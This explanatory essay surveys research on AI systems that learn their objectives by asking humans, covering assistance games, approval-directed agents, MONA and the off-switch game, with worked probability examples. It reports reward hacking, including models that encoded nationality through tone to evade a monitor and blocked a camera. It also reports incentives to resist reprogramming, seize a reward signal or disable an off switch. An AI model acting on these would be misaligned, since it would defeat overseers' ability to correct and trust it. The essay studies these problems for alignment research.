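# AI objectives that depend on asking humans: what prior work exists and how to find it

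## What it means for an AI's objective to depend on asking people

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. Newcomers often propose building an AI that checks with people before it makes a major decision and uses their answers to revise its beliefs about what is desirable. Such an AI would have a human-queried objective, meaning an objective that it learns at least partly by asking people questions while it works. This phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers have studied the idea for years under many names, in robotics, game theory, learning theory and informal writing on AI safety.

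*Layered Reward Modifiers*, a newcomer's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the proposal with an everyday example. The writer chooses coffee beans for a business and has the authority to switch beans, but makes the case to the owners first because they have seen that skipping this step breaks trust and causes confusion. An AI in the same job, with profit as its only goal, might switch without asking. The writer wonders whether an AI could learn the habit of consulting.

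Professionals have proposed much the same idea. Stuart Armstrong's *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* describes a version that he credits to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. In this version, a "well-motivated" AI asks people what they prefer and lays out the options and their consequences informatively. If their answers would depend on how a question is phrased, it asks how they want it phrased. This leaves open what the AI's objective is and why it would ask people at all.

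### Why a fixed objective looked dangerous

The proposal responds to an older worry about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer normally supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. The worry is that the system will give no weight to anything the designer forgot to include in that function.

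The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with this warning and adds two examples. King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. A vacuum robot earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

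Practitioners have met the same problem as Midas and the textbook vacuum robot with measures they actually use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points to the BLEU score for machine translation and the inception score for computer-generated images. Both are poor proxies for quality, and a system that optimises them directly produces degenerate output. Tasks such as answering email or running a business don't come with a score, as games do, and the user often has only an implicit understanding of what a good job would be. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on robots that learn from people, told Quanta Magazine for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that anyone on the street would say they want an autonomous car to avoid collisions. People do want that, but it is far from a complete description of how the car should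 drive.

Designers usually cope by revising the reward function until the behaviour looks right. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues observe in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) that this guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment. Leike and colleagues expect a higher-performing agent to be more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, though it may also be better at staying out of unsafe situations.

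The other worry is that an AI may resist correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a blog essay for lay readers, gives the example of an AI whose utility function (here, the same thing as a reward function) counts paperclips. Its owners change their minds and want staples. If the AI let them reprogram it, the world would contain fewer paperclips, so its objective gives it a reason not to cooperate. The essay's alternative is to leave the AI uncertain about its own utility function.

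If nobody can write the objective down, perhaps a machine can learn it. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah notes that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, and asks whether data about human behaviour could narrow down the right one. A reader objected in the comments that using data doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to specify what counts as "the human" and how to interpret contradictory behaviour, and can make the same kind of error there. Shah largely agreed, and explained that he was introducing the idea in order to present arguments that it is difficult and probably the wrong goal. The objection also applies to learning from questions and answers, and it comes up again in the mathematics below.

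### Five parts of the proposal

Suppose an assistant is tidying a company's files and could delete an old archive. Deleting it is worth +10 if nobody needs it and −100 if someone does, while doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant estimates a 20% chance that someone needs the archive. It could also ask, and asking has five parts.

1. A trigger. Something has to make the assistant stop at this archive and not at every temporary file. "Major decision" is not yet a trigger, because the assistant needs a way of recognising one.
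2. A question. "May I delete this?" and "Does anyone still use these files?" are different questions, and the same person might answer yes to both.
3. A human answer. Somebody gives it, perhaps in a hurry, perhaps without knowing what is in the archive. It also matters who that somebody is. Leike and colleagues put the problem of whose preferences should count outside the scope of their work while granting its importance.
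4. An update of beliefs. The 20% goes up or down, by an amount that depends on how reliable the assistant takes the answer to be.
5. A choice. The assistant deletes the archive, leaves it alone, or asks again.

Robotics researchers have had to specify all the details that a newcomer's sentence about checking with people mostly leaves out. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot keeps a probability distribution over what its task might be, based on every answer so far. Each question it could ask offers a choice between two actions, and the robot calculates how each possible answer would change that distribution. The aim is to earn more reward while asking as few questions as possible, which covers both when to ask and what to ask.

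The archive case doesn't yet include numbers for how much an interruption burdens a person or how often that person is right. We need both to judge whether the question is worth asking.

### Reward functions, queries and posteriors

The assistant in the archive case has two candidate reward functions. Deletion scores +10 under one and −100 under the other; doing nothing scores 0 under both. The arithmetic is the same whether the assistant is uncertain about someone's values or about a fact, such as whether someone needs the archive. In both cases, the assistant does not know which score deletion will get, and a person might.

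A query is any question the AI puts to a person, such as a comparison, a rating, a clarification or a request for permission. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. To learn how far to stay from obstacles and whether to move quickly or slowly, the robot shows a person several possible movements, and the person picks the one they like best. Mindermann and colleagues use more abstract queries, in which the designer compares whole reward functions.

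The posterior is the set of probabilities the AI gives to the possible reward functions once it has taken an answer into account. Bıyık and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of the movement, so that learning the reward function means learning the weights, which they write as ω. The robot begins with a prior, its probabilities before the question. After it has asked question Q and heard answer q, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

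P(ω | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) × P(ω)

In words, each candidate gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the answer.

The term P(q | Q, ω) is a model of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues adopt a common one, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so they pick better options more often but not always. For example, a robot might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that the person prefers a wide berth around the glasses by one unit of reward or that they prefer the short route by one unit. Under the model, someone who prefers the wide berth picks it about 73% of the time, and someone who prefers the short route picks the wide berth about 27% of the time. So when the person picks the wide berth once, the robot's probability that they prefer it rises from 50% to 73%. A second, independent pick of the wide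 berth raises it to 88%.

The rule assumes that its model of how people answer is correct, so the posterior rises just as fast if the person was distracted or said what they thought the robot's owner wanted to hear. This is the mathematical form of the objection to Shah. The designer no longer writes the reward function by hand, but still writes the formula that turns answers into beliefs about it.

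### What the answer is to the AI

Two systems can share all or most of this machinery and still have different objectives. People who discuss the proposal often switch between three interpretations of it without noticing.

On one reading, people's answers are evidence about a reward that exists regardless of what anyone says. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (2024) formalizes this. The agent's reward depends on its action, what it observes and the person's preferences, but the agent never sees the reward. It can query the person to reduce its uncertainty. Because its goal is the highest long-run average reward, it has a reason to ask good questions without being ordered to.

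In an assistance game, the AI's objective depends on a human, because the two share a goal that only the human knows at the start. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said he values these games as a way to think about AI without assuming an obvious and measurable goal. The AI does not have to adopt the person's wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

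If people's answers are evidence, there must be something they are evidence of. But people contradict themselves, and many conclude that humans have no true utility function. In the discussion under his essay, Shah suggested ranking all the possible courses of action, taking the best, and choosing a utility function under which it is optimal. A reader replied that he did not know how to define "best". This problem mostly doesn't arise in the archive case, because whether anyone needs the files is a matter of fact. It would arise if the question were what a company owes to future historians.

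On another reading, the approval itself is the objective. The assistant succeeds if the person says yes, regardless of any other fact about the archive. One deliberate design of this kind is the approval-directed agent, which picks the action its overseer would rate highest and has no separate goal.

Designers can also intend people's answers as evidence about the AI's goal but accidentally build an AI that treats the answers as the goal itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses a similar problem in an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to take control of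 the reward signal, regardless of what happens to the thing the reward was meant to indicate. This is a theoretical argument, not a measurement of how existing systems behave, but it is directly relevant to the proposal.

Asking may instead be a rule added to an AI that has some other objective. For example, the assistant's objective is to free as much storage as it can, and a separate rule blocks any deletion until a person agrees. The assistant need not revise its beliefs in response to the answer, so the update, one of the five parts, is missing. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, lists a topic of roughly this sort, "Querying the AGI user", alongside low impact. The page is about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a limited task, such as painting all cars pink.

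There are reasons to want a rule even if the AI has the right objective. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman imagines that the most powerful AIs basically do what people intend. They would still outperform people at practically every job and decide faster, which would create strong economic incentives to let them run companies. Making the AIs better informed would not reduce those incentives. The drawback of a rule is that the AI's own objective gives it no reason to care about the question it has to ask. For example, an assistant whose only objective is to free up storage would treat asking permission as a delay.

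The readings give different results when the human's answer is wrong. Suppose the manager says that nobody needs the archive, but the legal department does. If the assistant treats answers as evidence, deleting the archive lowers its own score by 100, so it had a reason to consider beforehand whether the manager would know. If it aims for approval, it has fully met its objective. If it follows a permission rule, it has complied with the rule and freed the storage it needed.

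Whether an assistant asks people can also depend on how confident it is of their answer. If it asks only to gather evidence, it has no reason to ask a question whose answer it already knows. If its objective is approval, it may act on a prediction that people would approve instead of asking them. Under a permission rule, it has to ask however confident it is. Anyone who promises that an AI will *always* check with people is therefore relying on such a rule, whatever else they say about its beliefs.

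Some designs don't fit neatly into any of this. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a small grid world in which an agent initially thinks its correct reward function is equally likely to be a banker's or a doctor's. The banker's function gives 10 for reaching money to the north, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope to the south, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The agent can walk one square west to its father or two squares east to its mother, and whichever parent it reaches tells it which career is correct. This has the form of learning from evidence, since the agent asks a question and updates on the answer. But the parents may disagree, and nothing else in the set-up makes either answer correct, so the agent's goal can depend on which parent it reaches first.

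## Proposals that make human approval the objective

Some designers have deliberately let people's judgement determine what an AI does, without trying to define what a good outcome is. The parents' answers play a similar role in the banker-and-doctor grid world. People discussed the idea on forums long before anyone ran an experiment on it.

### An early exchange about asking for clarification

In the early 2010s, a commenter on LessWrong responded to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the singularity, the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence and go on improving themselves. The commenter proposed teaching an AI human ideals the way engineers teach a system to read a particular person's handwriting, by training it instead of programming in rules. The most important part, the commenter added, was to train the AI "to ask for further clarification in ambiguous cases".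 This is almost word for word the newcomer's proposal, and it doesn't specify whether the answers are evidence of a goal or the goal itself.

The reply pointed to two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. The respondent drew from "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" the lesson that if you need to answer an AI's questions or give it instructions, "you're doing something wrong and it won't work". "Mirrors and Paintings" proposed instead that the AI examine human brains, through a scan or very precise inference from behaviour, and work out what people value without relying on their clumsy guesses about their own morals.

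The commenter had worked in software testing and wanted to know how anyone would check the result. If the scan reported that you really want to kill your father and sleep with your mother, and you denied it, either the scan would be right and you would be mistaken about yourself, or the machine would have a bug. It seems hard to tell which without asking you questions. The commenter therefore reversed the slogan, saying that if you *don't* need to answer the AI's questions, you're doing something wrong, at least for the first ten thousand scans or so.

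The respondent held that an AI has to be correct on strong theoretical grounds, because some questions can't even be put to a human. Tests would only check the assumptions, where that is possible. The same person admitted that nobody knew how to build such an AI. Both points still hold. Human answers can expose errors on questions that people understand but give no protection on the rest. Another suggestion in the thread was to treat what people tell the AI as testimony from unreliable witnesses, useful for finding hypotheses but too weak to confirm them.

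### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described approval-directed agents in a 2014 post in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a collection of about forty speculative posts on the design of safe AI. For each available action, such an agent estimates the rating its human overseer would give that action if they considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

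This differs from having a long-term goal. In chess, a program whose goal is to win plays the winning moves, even ones Hugh would call blunders, whereas Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker player's ability limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

Arthur can still carry out a long plan, but relies on Hugh to look ahead. Hugh should rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences. An assistant with the goal of freeing storage has a reason to stop its owner from restoring deleted files next week. An approval-directed assistant has no goal for next week's storage, and would interfere only if it predicted a high rating for doing so.

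Christiano argues for accepting the limit on ability largely because it makes the designer's mistakes less dangerous. An AI with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a motive to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves lackadaisically, and somebody probably notices. The design also commits people to less in advance. Hugh only has to evaluate the next action, not the whole future of the universe, and he can approve changes to Arthur's design or the appointment of a wiser overseer. Christiano hoped to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both in parallel.

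Arthur maximises over the ratings of the actions available now, not over future states of the world, though one reader asked whether picking the highest-rated action was still the goal-directedness that the design was meant to avoid. A harder problem is that Arthur has to predict Hugh, and might pursue goals internally to predict him well. Christiano proposed making the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. This has to stop at some level, since a computer can't consult anyone's approval before moving each number between registers. The proposal also assumes that designers can control how Arthur thinks, which is a strong assumption when they train the system rather than write it.

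Even with a perfectly honest overseer, the rating scale matters. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. This scale doesn't reflect that a collapse would kill him while a detour would only delay him a few minutes. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 in either case, and gives driving 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99, so Arthur takes it.

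Arthur consults Hugh only when he expects Hugh to rate that above the other available actions, whereas a permission rule like Schulman's would require him to ask. Christiano relied on Arthur choosing to consult Hugh as a way to deal with deep misunderstandings. This works if Arthur can tell that he might be misunderstanding something, but if he is confidently wrong about Hugh, he will also be wrong about whether Hugh would like to be consulted.

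### A question that nobody answers

In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano put the idea in a form that allows a proof. The task is to turn a box that answers yes-or-no questions into an AI that acts on its own and serves human values. He assumes that the box can take questions at least as expressive as mathematical notation, and that there is no set of questions on which a certain reference human would guess right more often than the box does.

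The AI chooses between two actions at a time. This doesn't really limit it, because a long enough series of binary choices can express any message. Before each choice, it queries the box about which action the user would prefer after thinking about the AI's situation for a very long time. It then takes the action to which the box gives the higher probability of being preferred.

To make this question mathematically precise, the designer first defines the user as a mapping from inputs to outputs, by giving examples and specifying how to learn a model from them. The designer then defines a simple interactive environment in which this hypothetical user deliberates. The deliberation can be very long, and the user might grow smarter, develop new branches of science or simulate a civilisation before deciding. The user then outputs a 0 or a 1, which stands for one of the two actions.

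For the proof, Christiano simplifies the last step. The user gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then picks one of the two actions at random, with probabilities that differ by the same amount as the utilities. In the archive case, suppose that after much thought the user puts keeping the files at 0.7 and deleting them at 0.4. The user then outputs "keep" with probability 65% and "delete" with probability 35%, a difference of 0.3, and the AI keeps the files. Like the graded ratings in the bridge example, the randomness makes the size of a preference count when the box is unsure of the facts.

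The theorem compares this AI, which we can call A, with any rival B. Let U₀ be the expected utility, in the user's considered judgement, if A makes all n decisions. Let U₁ be the utility if B makes the first decision and A makes the rest, and so on up to Uₙ, where B makes them all. When B takes over decision t from A, the utility changes by Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁. By the rule for the user's output, this is exactly how much more likely B's answer to that question is to be right than A's. Now add up the changes:

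(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁) = Uₙ − U₀

This is a telescoping sum, so every intermediate term cancels. With three decisions, for example, the utilities might be 0.50, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.62. B does better on the first question by 0.08, worse on the second by 0.03 and better on the third by 0.07, for a total of 0.12, which is B's advantage over A. So if B produces better results than A, B is also better on average at answering the questions that come up when B runs, here by 0.04. By assumption, the reference human can't answer questions better than the box, so putting that human in charge of the decisions can't be expected to produce better results either.

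This guarantee is relative to the box, and it is fairly loose if there are many decisions. Over a thousand decisions, an average shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point adds up to 1, the entire utility scale, so a box could look excellent on any single question and still lose a great deal of value overall.

The proof also assumes that the user's deliberation reaches a good outcome. Christiano says that the quality of the scheme depends on this, and that nobody can ever run the deliberation to check. The hypothetical user's experience would be nothing like ordinary life, and they might become convinced that they are in a simulation and behave erratically. Because nobody can run the deliberation, nobody can train the AI on examples of the questions it will actually face, so the designer has to hope that what it learns on other questions carries over. Christiano did not think these problems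 were fatal. He expected that a failed system would probably just not work, and he considered success more likely than a malignant failure. But he took the objections as a reason to look for designs that people can train on the real task.

Instead of asking a human, as in the newcomer's proposal, the AI asks a machine what a hypothetical person would answer after thinking for longer than any real person could. This avoids relying on a hurried manager who doesn't know what is in the archive, but no living person can confirm the answer.

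### Filling in the utility function by hand

In September 2021 a LessWrong writer proposed that an AI ask real people for the values of its utility function. To evaluate a possible future, the AI would send people a readable description of it, wait for a reply, and use the number they sent back as the utility. The idea came from a debugging trick. A programmer who can't get a function to work sets a breakpoint there, so that the program pauses whenever it reaches the function. The programmer then works out a sensible value by hand, types it in and lets the program continue.

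People are slow, so the AI would also learn a fast approximation of their judgments from the answers it had already received. It would search for a plan that scored well on the approximation, ask people to score the plan's predicted result, and use their score to correct the approximation. It would consult people when it was especially unsure, and perhaps also about any outcome with a high impact or strategic significance. The proposal specifies when to ask people, what to ask, what form the answer takes, how the AI learns from it and how the AI chooses a plan, which is more than most informal versions specify. The writer claimed that it would give the AI the right objective and a built-in way for people to correct its mistakes.

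Here people score outcomes, whereas Hugh scores actions. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring future is still goal-directed, even though a person supplies the score, and it can choose strange ways to reach a future whose description sounds good.

The main objection in the comments concerned the description. If a Go-playing AI defers to people for its values but can represent only board positions, even a bad player can label many obviously winning positions as good, and the AI will steer towards them. An AI in the real world instead starts from raw sensor data and forms whatever internal concepts help it predict, and these may not correspond to anything a person could sensibly score. The writer replied that the scheme requires only that people can interpret the AI's thinking. The critic disagreed, saying that the AI must also have learned the concept people want to find in it, and that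 somebody has to design for this because it doesn't happen by default.

Another commenter pointed out that no description can contain the whole future. A plan can score highly because it is good, or because its description leaves out the bad parts or uses persuasive language.

The writer answered both critics by letting people decline to give a number. If the AI asks about a future in which it "makes a ton of paperclips", they can refuse because the description leaves out whether the Earth still exists. They can also refuse when they don't understand the terms, which forces the AI to find concepts they do understand.

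This helps only when people notice a gap in the description. Someone who reads "the archive is gone and storage is free" may well ask whether anyone needed the files. The proposal also doesn't specify what the AI should do after a refusal. If the AI rewords the description until somebody gives a high number, the refusals will filter out confusing descriptions but not misleading ones.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

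In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built and tested an agent similar to the approval-directed agent. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They focused mainly on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later payoff and each step looks harmless by itself. They describe Christiano's account of approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target, which they make precise enough to test experimentally.

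Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is how the agent learns that a pointless-looking move pays off ten steps later. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place:

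rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training is short-sighted, or myopic, but the overseer considers the future when judging each action. The agent learns to take steps whose value the overseer can see, and gains nothing from setting up a trick that would raise its reward later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In one, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The model is rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then code that passed them but failed properly written tests. With MONA, it scored lower on the reward that the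 trainers could measure but higher on held-out tests of whether the code worked.

In another environment, the model reviews invented loan applications. It rewrites each one without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it described the same figures as "very little disposable income". The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality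 made no real difference to its decisions.

In one run, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden code. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The last environment is a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it earns more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, as long as this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight, the agent did the task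 less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to cheat by blocking the camera.

In these experiments, language models judged the test cases and monitored the loan summaries, and in the grid the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved well, so no human approved anything. The language-model tasks were only two steps long and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. The results are good evidence that short-sighted training removes the incentive for this kind of hack, but much weaker evidence about how well people would do as approvers.

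Approval has to depend on whether a plan *seems* good beforehand, not on how it turns out. In the loan task, the researchers tried using the outcome as the approval, with a frozen copy of the model finishing each episode. The hidden code came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Relying on a well-informed forecaster can also undo the protection. If the overseer takes its ratings from a prediction market, the traders may spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without knowing it.

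MONA has the same drawback as Christiano's chess player. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. The limit is somewhat looser than "the weaker of the two", since people can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can exceed human performance for that reason. They still advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered low enough to handle with better monitoring.

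MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is still rewarded immediately, and the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, whether or not it is good. The researchers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Deleting the archive is a single step, so if the overseer wrongly believes that nobody needs the files, MONA will train the assistant to delete them.

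## Treating human answers as evidence about an unknown objective

Unlike MONA, treating people's answers as evidence about what they want gives an assistant a reason to doubt a mistaken overseer. The standard model for this approach is the assistance game.

### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the definition consists of:

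- a set of possible states of the world, s
- a set of actions for each player, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both players act
- a set of possible reward parameters, θ, which describe what the human wants
- a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- starting probabilities for s and θ, and a discount factor γ.

The human observes θ and the robot doesn't, though both know the starting probabilities. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, receive the same reward and observe each other's actions. A pair of policies is optimal if it has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

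Because the robot is learning, the human may do better by acting differently than they would alone. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the human's θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If the human maximizes immediate reward, they make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 of immediate reward, but a robot that takes this to mean their preferences are nearly equal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

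The human does better by teaching, but only if the robot recognises that the human is teaching. The robot also has to interpret the purpose of spoken answers, since "I don't mind" could be a precise report of θ, the unknown objective, or a way to end the conversation.

### Why the robot asks

The robot asks questions because its reward depends on θ and an answer can help it choose better, not because the definition tells it to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine someone teaching a robot to make coffee. The person explains the steps and shows the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for. Asking earns no reward by itself, but the robot expects to make better coffee afterwards. If interrupting the person lowers the reward, the robot weighs that loss against the expected improvement.

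Rohin Shah and co-authors argued in 2020 that an assistance game is better than learning a reward function first and acting on it later. Their reason, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, is that a single policy both learns and acts, so behaviours such as teaching and asking can emerge. An assistant of this kind could clear out temporary files while the manager is in a meeting and ask about the archive afterwards.

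In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learning usually comes before acting. People judge a model's outputs, designers fit a reward function to the judgements, and training adjusts the model to score highly on it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards a single highly rated reply, which discourages the model from asking a clarifying question that would help only later in the conversation.

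An AI that can't learn any more about its objective may as well maximise the average of its candidate reward functions. In the archive case, the average value of deletion is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so an assistant that can't learn more leaves the archive alone and scores 0. If it can still ask someone who knows whether the archive should be deleted, it can score higher on average.

### What deferring is worth

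*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off, and how much better it is for the robot to consult the human than to decide alone. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

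A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot compares the expected values:

deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

deciding alone: max(E[U], 0)

For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

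In the archive case, a reliable person approves the deletion in the 80% of cases where nobody needs the files and refuses in the other 20%, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If the assistant decides alone, its best option is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Even if there were only a 1% chance that someone needed the files, deferring would be worth 9.9, compared with 8.9 for deleting without asking.

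All of this value comes from the connection between the person's decision and U. If the manager tossed a coin, deferring would be worth half of −12, or −6, and the assistant would do better to leave the archive alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human's decision to lightning that happens to hit the robot, since neither carries information about whether the action was good.

Real people fall somewhere between a reliable expert and a coin. Suppose the manager gives the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not anyone needs the archive. Wrong refusals reduce the value of deferring by 0.8 × e × 10 = 8e, and wrong approvals reduce it by 0.2 × e × 100 = 20e. Deferring is then worth

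8 − 28e

which reaches zero at e = 2/7, or about 29%. Most of the loss comes from wrong approvals, although they happen only a quarter as often as wrong refusals, because losing a needed archive is so costly.

*The Off-Switch Game* derives a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

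Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human's choices depend more closely on U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a large second term is a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

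This analysis assumed a particular shape for the robot's beliefs and for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

An AI can be too uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy indication of what a customer wants. When they made the robot treat this indication as less reliable than it was, the robot deferred more readily but produced less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that discounts good evidence often proposes the wrong action.

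### Updating on an answer that may be wrong

In the off-switch game, deferring means letting the person decide. An assistant that treats the person's answer as evidence differs slightly because it updates its beliefs and then makes the decision itself.

Suppose the assistant asks whether the archive is safe to delete. From past experience, it expects this manager to say "safe to delete" 95% of the time when nobody needs the files, and 10% of the time when somebody does. Before asking, it puts the chance of need at 20%. It will hear "safe to delete" in two kinds of case:

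- nobody needs the files and the manager says so: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
- somebody needs them but the manager says they are safe: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

Together these make up 78% of cases. Bayes' rule gives the chance of need after hearing "safe to delete" as

0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

Deletion is now worth about 0.974 × 10 − 0.026 × 100, or roughly 7.2, so the assistant deletes the files. If the manager says the files are not safe to delete, the chance that they are needed rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 82%, and the assistant keeps them. Before hearing the answer, the assistant values the question at 0.78 × 7.2, or about 5.6. This is less than the 8 that a perfect informant would be worth, but well above 0.

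Deleting the archive is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it is below 1 in 11 (about 9.1%), the point where the expected gain and loss balance. This threshold also explains the 2/7 in the off-switch calculation. When the manager errs two times in seven, an approval lowers the chance of need from 20% to exactly 1 in 11. With a less reliable manager, the chance would stay above 1 in 11 even after an approval, so an assistant that updates on answers would keep the archive despite having permission to delete it.

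The result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the manager doesn't know that the legal department uses the archive, they might say "safe to delete" half the time when somebody needs it. After that answer, the chance that somebody needs the archive would be 0.10 ÷ 0.86, or about 12%, and deleting it would have an expected value of about −2.8. An assistant that still assumed a 10% error rate would wrongly treat the answer as sufficient evidence and delete the files.

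### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The assistant's reason to defer also shrinks as it learns. Suppose it reads years of access logs and lowers its estimate of the chance of need to 0.1%. Deleting without asking is now worth 9.89. Deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 9.99 − 10.09e, so deleting without asking is better once the person is wrong more than about 1% of the time. If the assistant becomes certain, any chance of human error makes deferring the worse choice. *The Off-Switch Game* proves the general version: a robot certain of the human's preferences has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

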